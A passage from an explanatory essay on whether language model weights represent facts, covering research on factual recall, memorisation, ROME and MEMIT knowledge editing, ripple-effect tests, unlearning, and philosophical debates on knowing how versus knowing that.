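To establish the order, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen parts of the prompt over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

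The researchers applied the model's final scoring step to the subject's vector and took the top 50 tokens to see what the vector contained. By the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens were words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for Iron Man. The share of such words fell by about 88% when the researchers cancelled what ten consecutive early MLP layers added at the subject's position, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention there. The weights of the early MLP layers therefore seem to supply most of this information, which fits the view of those layers as key-value memories.

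The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This looks like the blends that McClelland and Rumelhart's networks produced, although the scoring step reads vectors before the last layer only approximately.

The third step looks more like retrieval. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top token was the model's eventual answer. On average, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th among some 50,000 tokens in the subject's vector, so attention had selected it rather than just passing on the most prominent token. The relation acts like a query, and the subject's vector acts like a record with many fields. But this record didn't exist before the prompt arrived. It is a temporary activation that the model uses its weights to compute again each time someone asks about the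 subject.

Some of the weights used in the third step come closer to being stored entries. Each attention layer has several heads, which have their own weights and gather information from the prompt separately. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of some head linked a token in the subject's name directly to that answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and the heads that came up most often encoded hundreds of them. This is some evidence that the weights encode particular subject-answer pairs, but the pairs in a head share its matrices.

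### Adding up to "Paris"

A model's final scores are roughly sums of what its various parts contribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this to divide the score for a factual answer into four kinds of contribution:

$$s(w)=s_{\text{subject}}(w)+s_{\text{relation}}(w)+s_{\text{mixed}}(w)+s_{\text{MLP}}(w)$$

Here $s(w)$ is the score of a possible next word $w$. Subject heads attend to the subject and favour words connected with it. Relation heads attend to the relation and favour words of the right type, such as countries. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position also favour words of the right type.

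An invented example for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" shows how the right answer can win without being the clear favourite of any contribution:

| Contribution | Paris | France | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The subject heads alone would make the model answer "France", the relation heads "London" and the MLP layers "Rome", while the mixed heads can't decide between "Paris" and "France". Yet "Paris" wins easily because it does fairly well everywhere. If these were the only four words, the softmax function would give it a probability of

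$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+3e^{6}}\approx 0.87$$

The model in the example would still answer "Paris" if it lost any one of the four contributions, although losing the subject heads would lower the probability of "Paris" to 57%. So recall can be redundant even when no single contribution is enough to produce the answer. If the model lost both the subject heads and the mixed heads, "London" and "Rome" would overtake "Paris". If it lost the relation heads and the MLP layers, it would answer "France". Both mistakes are plausible, and neither comes from looking in the wrong row of a table.

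Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied the model Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts. After leaving out several parts of the model that lowered the right answer's score, they found that subject heads supplied 18% of that score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. Subject heads often favoured irrelevant facts. For example, one still favoured "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads hardly depended on the subject. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the five main relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model did no worse on average at naming the right sport.

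They also removed each contribution's direct effect on the scores. On questions about which country something is in, removing the subject heads' contribution increased the average penalty from 0.51 to about 1.8, roughly equivalent to the probability of the right answer falling from 60% to 17%. Removing the relation heads' contribution was equivalent to that probability falling to under 2%. But the effects varied a lot. On questions about the main nutrient in various foods, removing the relation heads' contribution increased the penalty by only 11%.

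The answers ranked just below the correct one are what we would expect from reconstruction. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, "France" came first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. For Stephen Hawking's university, "Edinburgh", "Manchester" and "Oxford" came just behind "Cambridge". If the model had simply found the right row in a database, we would have no reason to expect "Belgium" to rank so high. However, these wrong answers were only runners-up. Geva and colleagues analysed only prompts that the models answered correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues required the right answer to be among the top ten. Showing that real errors arise the same way would require similar measurements on prompts that a model gets wrong.

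A single part of a model does sometimes select the right answer by itself. Geva and colleagues found that a single attention layer often ranked the right answer first. Chughtai and colleagues found a mixed head in Pythia-2.8b that ranked "Italy" above every other word when prompted for the country of the Colosseum. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, they found a relation head that gave "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, apparently because earlier layers had already copied information about the athlete to the words "plays the sport of". They expect larger models to have more sophisticated mechanisms.

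The roles of MLP layers and attention in factual recall also differ between families of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but finds that recall in Qwen-type models depends more on attention. This can be reconciled with the evidence that Qwen2.5-7B has MLP neurons for particular people and things if those neurons help to identify the subject and attention is then mainly responsible for supplying the fact.

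### Text that comes out word for word

Models can also reproduce long passages exactly, which looks much more like copying out a stored item. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 without a mistake. They divided such passages into three categories:

- Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and religious texts.
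- Reconstruction covers passages that follow a simple template, such as a list of increasing numbers. A model can reproduce such a passage even if it never appeared in training.
- Recollection covers everything else, including passages that appeared only a few times.

"Reconstruction" is narrower here than in the contrast with retrieval, since it covers only the filling in of templates.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text in Pythia models of every size, but the share of recollection rose from 4.49% in a model with 70 million parameters to 11.34% in one with 12 billion. Recollection also grew faster than the other two categories until late in the largest model's training. Robins worried that the effect of one experience disappears in a shared network. Recollection suggests that the effect of a few passages can survive much further training, at least in large models. However, many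 of the recollected passages were legal or religious texts, and the researchers suspect that they were slight variations on common ones. The model may have memorised the common version and a few small differences.

Prashanth and colleagues sorted passages by their text and how often it appeared, not by what happens inside the model, so their categories may not match different mechanisms. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained separate networks to sort memorised passages and compared many ways of grouping them. One grouping that merged reconstruction with recollection scored 83.1, while several that kept more categories apart scored around 60. The merged grouping may have scored higher partly because it had fewer categories to tell apart.

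Perfect recitation shows that a model's weights contain enough information to determine the rest of a passage from its opening words, but not that they contain a copy of it. The model produces a prayer one token at a time, and at each step it could add up contributions as it does for "Paris". If the training data contained the prayer thousands of times, the right token would score far higher than the others at every step. Recitation also seems to rely heavily on the specialised weights that Merullo and colleagues deleted, but weights can be specialised without forming a copy.

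### Content without copies

If a model reconstructs its answers, that is evidence against the weights holding a separate copy of each fact, but not against their representing facts. A JPEG file, for instance, stores how much of various wave patterns each small block of a photograph contains, rather than the colour of each pixel. To display a pixel, software adds up the patterns, so a single stored number can affect every pixel in its block. The software reconstructs the photograph each time someone opens the file, but the file still represents what the photograph shows.

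Ramsey could compare the weights to Dennett's pocket calculator instead of a file. The calculator also works out each answer afresh, and he would say that its circuits don't represent the sums. Since both the file and the calculator reconstruct their outputs, reconstruction can't show that weights do represent facts, either.

For arbitrary facts, though, weights resemble the file more than the calculator. A calculator can add numbers that nobody has added before because every sum follows from one general procedure, but no general procedure implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris rather than Lyon. If the prompt doesn't say where it is, something in the weights must be specific enough to make "Paris" the likelier answer. Ramsey could reply that being specific isn't enough to make something a representation, since the sag in a car's spring is also specific to a past load.

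The experiments on recall also raise the question of which content the weights would have. In our table, the subject heads connect the tower with France and Paris, and the relation heads favour cities. Neither contribution alone has the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and they combine only in the last vector, which is an activation. Someone who thinks that weights represent facts could say that all the contributing weights represent this fact together, as many numbers in a JPEG file together determine the colour of a pixel. A more cautious view is that the weights represent associations, such as one between the tower and Paris, and that only activations represent the complete fact. This view fits the results for Pythia-2.8b fairly well. It is harder to reconcile with the heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that link a subject directly to an answer, because a head that mainly connects landmarks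 with their cities would come close to containing the whole fact.

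## What does editing a fact in the weights change?

If a model's weights represent facts, an engineer should be able to change one fact by changing the right weights, and whatever the model infers from that fact should change too. Researchers have tried this many thousands of times through knowledge editing, which means changing a trained model to give a new answer about a chosen fact while its other answers stay the same. Their results depend a lot on which other answers they checked.

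### One correction to one matrix

The best-known method for editing a fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing. It treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, $W$, as a memory for pairs of keys and values. To edit the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, ROME uses a key $k_*$ that identifies the tower and a value $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Rome".

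ROME gets the key by running the model on texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averaging the vectors that reach $W$ at the last token of the name. It gets the value by searching for a vector that makes "Rome" probable when the layer outputs it at that token. The search also penalises vectors that change how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

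ROME then has to find a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys the layer already uses and the columns of $V$ their values, and let $C=KK^{\top}$. ROME assumes that training made the total squared difference between $WK$ and $V$ as small as possible, which means that $WC=VK^{\top}$. If we minimise the same difference for $W'$ but insist that $W'k_*=v_*$, the condition gains one term, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

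$$W'C=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the old condition and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives $W'=W+\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The requirement that $W'k_*=v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The vector $v_*-Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the one the matrix now returns. The vector $C^{-1}k_*$ determines how much of the correction each input receives. Since $C$ measures how strongly the existing keys point in each direction, multiplying by its inverse reduces the correction along directions that many keys share. The denominator is a single number that scales the correction so that the matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. Nobody has a list of the keys that a layer learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

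### Did we edit one fact or two?

We can try the formula on the four-weight matrix $W=\sqrt2\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It returns $(1,1)$ for the key $k_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)$ for the key $k_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Suppose we want $k_1$ to return $(-1,1)$ instead, and suppose that $C=I$, so that no direction is more common than another. The gap is $(-2,0)$, the denominator is 1, and

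$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&0\\0&\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-2\\0\end{pmatrix}\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt2}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-\sqrt2\\0&\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns $(-1,1)$ for $k_1$ and still returns $(1,-1)$ for $k_2$. If the layer receives only these two keys, the edit is perfect.

But the original matrix could equally have stored one input-output pair for $(1,0)$ and another for $(0,1)$. The edit changes the answer for $(1,0)$ from $(\sqrt2,0)$ to $(0,0)$, and the answer for $(0,1)$ from $(0,\sqrt2)$ to $(-\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$. If these pairs were the stored facts, the edit damaged both. So whether we edited one fact depends on which input-output pairs we count as the stored facts.

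When $C=I$ and the keys have length 1, the answer for any other key $k$ changes by $(k_*\cdot k)(v_*-Wk_*)$, so the side effects depend on how much the keys overlap. If $(1,0)$ came up four times as often as $(0,1)$, $C$ would be different, and the same edit would move the answer for $(1,0)$ by 0.57 instead of 1.41. But it would move the answer for $(0,1)$ by 2.26, and the answer for $k_2$, which did not change when $C=I$, by 1.2. ROME therefore changes answers less along directions that are common in Wikipedia, whether or not those directions have anything to do with facts.

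ROME's key also identifies only the subject. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the relation comes after "Tower", so the edited layer adds the same new value at "Tower" as it would in a sentence about the tower's height. If the edit changes only the model's answers about location, that is because later layers use the altered vector differently for different questions.

### What should change along with the answer?

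If a model has a separate disposition for each prompt, editing one should change only the answer to that prompt. If the answers depend on a common factor for the fact, editing that factor should also change the answers to paraphrases. If the model uses the fact as a belief in inference, editing the belief should also change answers about its consequences, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in. On all three views, the model's answer for the Louvre should still be Paris.

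Ramsey could accept an edit that also changed the network's answers to paraphrases, since one structure can ground many dispositions. It would be harder for him to explain an edit that also changed its answers about what follows from the fact.

To test edits, Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false statements, each with differently worded prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects. For the tower, a neighbour would be something else in Paris. They counted an edit as successful on a prompt if the new answer became more probable than the true one. For neighbours, the true answer had to remain more probable. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL:

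| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Further training on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |

ROME's edits look like changes to a common factor, whereas those in the last row look more like changes to the answer to a single prompt. Since the model is the same in both cases, how far an edit spreads depends partly on the editing method, and we can't simply infer the model's original organisation from these scores. The scores do show that one change to GPT-2 XL's weights can alter the answers to many differently worded questions, which changing one entry in a look-up table could not do.

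Some of ROME's effects extended beyond paraphrases of the edited fact. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. It still wrote that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The new details fit a medical career, but the model could have produced them by associating Curie with medicine, without any inference.

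### Ten thousand edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a method called MEMIT, which inserts thousands. It puts all the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and all the gaps into a matrix $R$, and adds

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

to the old weights. Here $C_0$ stands for the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old pairs count against the new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't insist that each new key return exactly the new value. In our example, with $C_0=I$, it would move the answer for $k_1$ only halfway, from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$. In a real model it spreads the change over several layers, which were layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, and each layer makes up part of the remaining gap.

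After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbours, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, the score expected from guessing randomly between the old and new answers. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) later found that MEMIT's neighbour score also declined steadily when it made edits one at a time.

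MEMIT's edits, like ROME's, work in only one direction, so an engineer has to enter "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested consequences systematically. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. They checked six things:

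- Logical generalisation: the new brother should have Prince as a sibling.
- Composition with facts about the new answer: a question about the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- Composition with facts about another subject: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should now include Carminowe.
- Aliases: Prince Roger Nelson should have the new brother too.
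- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

The scores cover only edits that had worked on the edited fact itself and questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across models. The methods nearly always passed the alias test, which is close to a paraphrase test. For GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and just under 38% on each kind of composition.

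ROME also scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, so the model usually lost other facts about the subject that it had known before. We might expect this if the altered vector at "Prince" affects every question about him. But MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight changes, did slightly worse at 34.4%, so ROME's choice of key can't be the whole explanation.

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures for each of three models. In GPT-2 XL, the model output the old answer in only 27% of them, something like "unknown" in 31%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 42%. The old answers should have survived if the edit had changed one isolated disposition, and the right new answers should have appeared if it had changed a belief that the model used in inference. Often neither happened, and the edit disrupted related answers instead.

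*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) suggests that such side effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal space. This fits our example, where an edit spread to other keys because they overlapped with the edited one. Other researchers have linked the spread of edits to similarity between facts' embeddings or gradients. But overlap needn't follow logic. Two towers may have similar vectors even though moving one tells us nothing about the other. "Prince's brother" and "Carminowe's brother" may have quite different vectors even though knowing one answer gives us the other. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), logical generalisation is the hardest kind of ripple effect to get right.

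A missing ripple effect is evidence against the model having a belief that it uses in inference, but not against the weights representing the fact. Suppose a database has one row for the Eiffel Tower's city and another for its country. Changing the city to Rome leaves the tower in France, yet both rows are representations if anything is. A language model has probably read many times that the tower is in France, so it may not need to work this out from "Paris". This may explain why logical generalisation was harder for famous subjects. ROME's score on GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, about which a model presumably has many more facts that need changing.

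Cohen and colleagues also left the weights alone and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This did better than ROME by more than 10 percentage points for GPT-NeoX and 29 for LLaMA. So these models can draw consequences from a new fact when it is in the prompt, and their failures after ROME don't come simply from an inability to combine facts. Cummins would have expected this result, because a system can use a fact in the prompt as a premise, which it can't do with a rule it merely executes. However, ROME may just be a poor way to put a fact into weights, in which case we can learn little from its failures about facts that got there through training.

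### What would a rational model do?

Testing an edit's consequences requires knowing what they should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe twelve problems with treating an edit as a rational change of belief. If someone edits a model to output that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, for instance, it isn't clear whether its other outputs should make both men American or both Canadian. It is also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes if a language model is better understood as simulating many writers than as having one set of beliefs. Training a model to predict text never required it to revise its beliefs, so a few more steps of similar training may not produce rational revision.

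Their experiment avoids some of these problems by using an artificial world. They took people, places and other things from Wikidata, a public database, and decided that some properties would make others likely. For example, where a person studied affected her probable occupation. They wrote a corpus of 204 million tokens about this world and trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on it. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus to calculate how probable each statement should be after an edit.

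They then edited the transformer by training it briefly on the new fact, allowing only a rank-one change to each of the relevant matrices. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. According to the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer's answer didn't change accordingly. Across all the edits that should have changed such an answer, the transformer got the edited fact right 100% of the time and the consequence right 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

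This is a clear failure, but the standard is strict. The Bayesian model predicts Coates's occupation from where she studied and gives no special weight to the sentences about her occupation, which the transformer was trained on. A person who had often read that Coates was a Hollywood producer would probably still believe it after learning that she had gone to a different university.

The transformer also failed simpler tests. After the edit, it did not assign a high probability to the statement that its new sentence about Coates was true. But its probabilities for logically related sentences were already incoherent before the edit, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn a fact without learning what follows from it, but not that language models generally do this.

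### Tests that let the model finish its sentence

The high scores for edited prompts and paraphrases also overstate how well editing works. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing on questions that models had actually answered wrong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of these answers, whereas earlier evaluations had reported about 96%.

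Most of the difference came from how researchers score answers. One test question is whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. In the usual test, researchers feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and check whether it predicts the next token. Even if the model would have begun with the wrong name, they supply "Horacio" and give it credit for predicting "Coppola". They also stop the test once the output is as long as the correct answer, so they miss any errors the model would have generated next.

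When Yang and colleagues let edited models write their own answers, the success rate of a refined version of ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on the edited questions and from 74.4% to 41.1% on paraphrases. The rate for GRACE, another editing method, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because its edited models gave the right answer and then continued with false information. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods' average success rate was only about 10%.

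A model may acquire a disposition to produce "Coppola" after "Horacio" without acquiring one to answer the question. An account of edits in terms of dispositions therefore has to distinguish the two instead of calling both "the new fact".

Work in 2026 has concentrated on making more edits without damaging the model. *HiEdit* (2026) tests 8,000 edits, made one at a time, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests up to 20,000. But *HoReN* (2026) still defines a successful edit by the model's answers to the edited question, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated question. Cohen and colleagues' benchmark remains in use, though scores on it are hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried 100 edits and scored only those that had worked, which left between 18 and 99, depending on the condition.

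*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports much better results on the consequences of edited facts. Its method trains the model on stories that include the new facts and on questions that need several steps, rather than calculating a correction to a matrix. On one benchmark, a Qwen3 model trained this way scored 97.9% on the edited questions and 82.8% on unseen multi-step questions. A comparison method that relied on facts in the prompt scored 91.2% on the unseen questions.

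So changing the weights can change many of a fact's consequences, and ROME's poor results must be partly due to the method itself. But Ramsey could still say that the weights only dispose the model to produce the new fact in its activations or its written output, and that the model then reasons from it.

### Why an edit can succeed in the wrong place

Tracing where a fact appears in a model barely helps to predict where an edit will work best. One reason is that ROME's formula changes the matrix by exactly enough to close the gap between the value it returns now and the value the engineer wants. The edited matrix $W'$ would therefore return the new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ even if the old value had been random numbers. The edit can work without the matrix having contained the old fact, as long as the key picks out the subject and later layers respond to the new value in the right way.

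Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. If that is right, an edit at layer 17 shows that the layer can hold the fact, but doesn't show that the layer held it before the edit. MEMIT's success supports this, since it spreads each new fact over several layers that the engineers chose beforehand.

If a single new vector at "Tower" makes the model answer "Rome" to many differently worded questions, the layers after the edited one must use that vector fairly systematically. But the vector is an activation, so the experiment is better evidence that later layers read the tower's location from an activation than that the edited weights had represented it.

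An edited fact may have a clearer location in the weights than the fact it replaced. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the rank-one form of ROME's correction can help identify the edited layer. If we know the correction, we can subtract it and recover the earlier model exactly. The correction is the kind of separate, removable item that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not find when they compared their two networks.

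The correction is separate and we can remove it, like a database row, but it doesn't contain a fixed answer. In our example, it adds $(-2,0)$ to whatever the matrix returns for $k_1$. That turns $(1,1)$ into $(-1,1)$, but if the matrix had returned $(3,0)$ for the same key, the result would be $(1,0)$. The correction's effect on an answer therefore depends on all the weights around it.

### What remains after unlearning

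Editing replaces an answer, while unlearning tries to remove one, for instance because a model has learned somebody's home address or how to make a weapon. In our four-weight example, the old answer is gone. The edited matrix would be the same whatever value $k_1$ had returned before, so nobody could work out that value from it. But a language model has many other layers, and its failure to give the old answer doesn't show that the answer is gone from those layers too.

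Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the difference between hiding information and removing it precise. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could work out from general knowledge. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, then unlearning has removed the information only if

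$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is zero if founding the organisation in the other year would have made no predictable difference to the weights.

They estimated how much information remained by training unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then testing them on other lost facts, chosen so that the first set wouldn't help the models guess them. The models recovered at least 88% of their earlier accuracy on facts from the original training. Some of that accuracy would have come from lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple choice. But the extra training hadn't taught the models the answers, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

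Facts that researchers added in a later round of training seem to have been easier to remove than facts learned in the main training. This is another reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from facts added after main training, including edited ones.

The unlearned models no longer tended to answer correctly, but much of what had grounded that tendency was still there. As with the glass wrapped in packing material, whether they have lost the disposition or something only masks it depends on which conditions we count. Either way, a model's answers to ordinary questions are a poor guide to what its weights contain. A company that has promised to delete an address, for example, can't show that it has done so just by asking the model for it. *K-Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes unlearning methods that change weights for relying on the assumption that question-and-answer tests are enough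 to reveal what knowledge remains.

The unlearned models rule out the simple view that storing a fact just means being disposed to give the right answer when asked. Ramsey can still say that the hidden facts only ground dispositions. They outlast the dispositions he wanted to reduce them to, but they could ground a different one, the disposition to answer correctly again after a little more training. Deeb and Roger's measure doesn't settle whether the hidden facts are representations, because a car's spring could also keep information about an old load, even after a mechanic had straightened it enough for the car to drive normally.

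## Do language models know facts or know how to produce them?

Neural network researchers often describe what the weights hold as know-how. David Rumelhart, a founder of modern connectionism, wrote in 1989 that almost all the knowledge in such models is "implicit in the structure of the device that carries out the task". *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* cites this remark as a sign of how much cognitive science relies on knowing how. If a model's weights hold only know-how, they may not hold the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. That depends on how know-how relates to knowledge of facts, which philosophers disagree about.

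### The chess player who memorised every maxim

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't notice which maxim applies or can't see how to apply it. So knowing how to play chess well must be different from knowing a set of truths about chess.

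Ryle's target was the view that people act intelligently by first considering a proposition about how to act. Considering a proposition is also something that one can do intelligently or stupidly. If doing it intelligently required considering a further proposition, nobody could ever begin. He gives the example of a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. The teacher offers an extra premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and still can't see it, and a third or fourth extra premise won't help either. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference. (Dennett's argument that some of a system's know-how must remain tacit follows the same pattern.)

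Know-how in this sense is more than a disposition. Ryle contrasts a circus seal drilled to perform tricks with a recruit who learns to shoot and read maps. The seal acquires a blind habit, whereas the recruit learns to recognise and correct his own mistakes. Saying that weights hold know-how is therefore a stronger claim than Ramsey's, which compares weights to things like vases, which are disposed to break but have no skill at breaking.

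Ryle also argued that knowing a fact takes know-how. Suppose a man once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it in a list of road distances. But when he is told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, and he can't correct other people's wrong estimates of the distance to Henley. According to Ryle, we would say that he no longer knows that distance, because he can't use the fact he recites.

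### If knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction in *Knowing How* (2001). On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. Part of their case is linguistic. *Knowledge How*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that "Mary knows how to play the piano" closely resembles "Mary knows where her piano is", and the second sentence plainly means that Mary knows the answer to a question.

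Intellectualists, who reduce know-how to factual knowledge, can resist Ryle's regress by denying that people have to consider a fact in order to use it. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because she knows this will open the door, and she may do so automatically, without considering any proposition about doors. Some philosophers have tried to rebuild the regress without that premise by claiming that using factual knowledge always takes further know-how. Intellectualists reply that using know-how would then presumably take further know-how too, so Ryle would face the same regress.

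A different objection seems harder to answer. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a truth about how to swim, but she still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson say that to know how to swim, she must know this truth under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly by thinking of the way of swimming in a manner that lets her carry it out. Critics find this notion obscure and suspect that it brings in know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it clearer by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already perform.

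If the intellectualists are right, a model whose weights hold only know-how still knows at least one fact, but that fact may only be about answering, for instance that "Paris" is a way to answer a certain question correctly. Knowing this is close to knowing where the Eiffel Tower is, but a tourist could memorise the right reply to a question in Hungarian without understanding either. She would know that the reply was a way to answer the question without knowing what the question was about. Intellectualism therefore doesn't by itself show that a model with know-how in its weights knows facts about the tower.

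### If knowing that is a kind of knowing how

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, propose the opposite reduction. On their account, to know a fact is to know how to do four things and to exercise that know-how:

- represent the fact
- ground the representation in the fact
- use the representation to guide action when needed
- store traces of the representation

On one view, a stored trace is probably something like a set of connection weights that activates the relevant representation under suitable conditions. When you aren't thinking about the Eiffel Tower, your knowledge of where it is would be something like "structure latent in the weight configurations of a neural network".

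Their argument is mostly about brains. They borrow a standard from Jerry Fodor: a system that executes stored instructions knows *that* those are the operations to perform, while a system that performs its operations without instructions only knows *how* to perform them. (Cummins would deny that executing an instruction is enough for knowledge.) Neuroscientists have found nothing in the brain like a processor that reads instructions from a separate memory. Brains learn new computations by changing the circuits that perform them, so by Fodor's standard they have know-how. Training changes a language model's weights in much the same way.

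If they are right, a model could know facts even if its weights hold only know-how, because factual knowledge consists of stored know-how when it isn't being used. This doesn't show that the weights represent anything, since the representation that a stored trace produces in a language model would be an activation.

The account also sets conditions that a model may not meet. If an engineer edits a model to place the tower in Rome, the model might represent, store and use that claim, but it wouldn't know it, because there is no such fact to ground the representation. When a model's answer is true, its connection with the fact runs through people who saw the tower or read about it and then wrote about it. Piccinini and Hetherington concentrate on knowledge that animals get from their surroundings, so they don't say whether such an indirect connection is enough.

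Piccinini and Hetherington also show why rephrasing alone can't settle whether know-how reduces to factual knowledge or factual knowledge to know-how. If Mary knows how to swim, an intellectualist can say that she knows that something is a way to swim. Piccinini and Hetherington can reply that she knows how to represent accurately that it is a way to swim, which the intellectualist can turn back into knowledge of a fact, and so on forever. They conclude that we have to look at how knowledge works. The question is still open. Longworth (2025) asks whether factual knowledge is a capacity or something categorical, which is close to asking whether it is a disposition or the basis of one. But Ryle would agree with Piccinini and Hetherington that someone who knows a fact can use it, and researchers can test whether a language model can too.

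### Who directed "A Journey Through Time"?

The best-known test of this kind is simple. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) taught language models facts in one order and asked about the same facts in the other. For example, a model might learn that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" and then be asked who the director of "A Journey Through Time" is.

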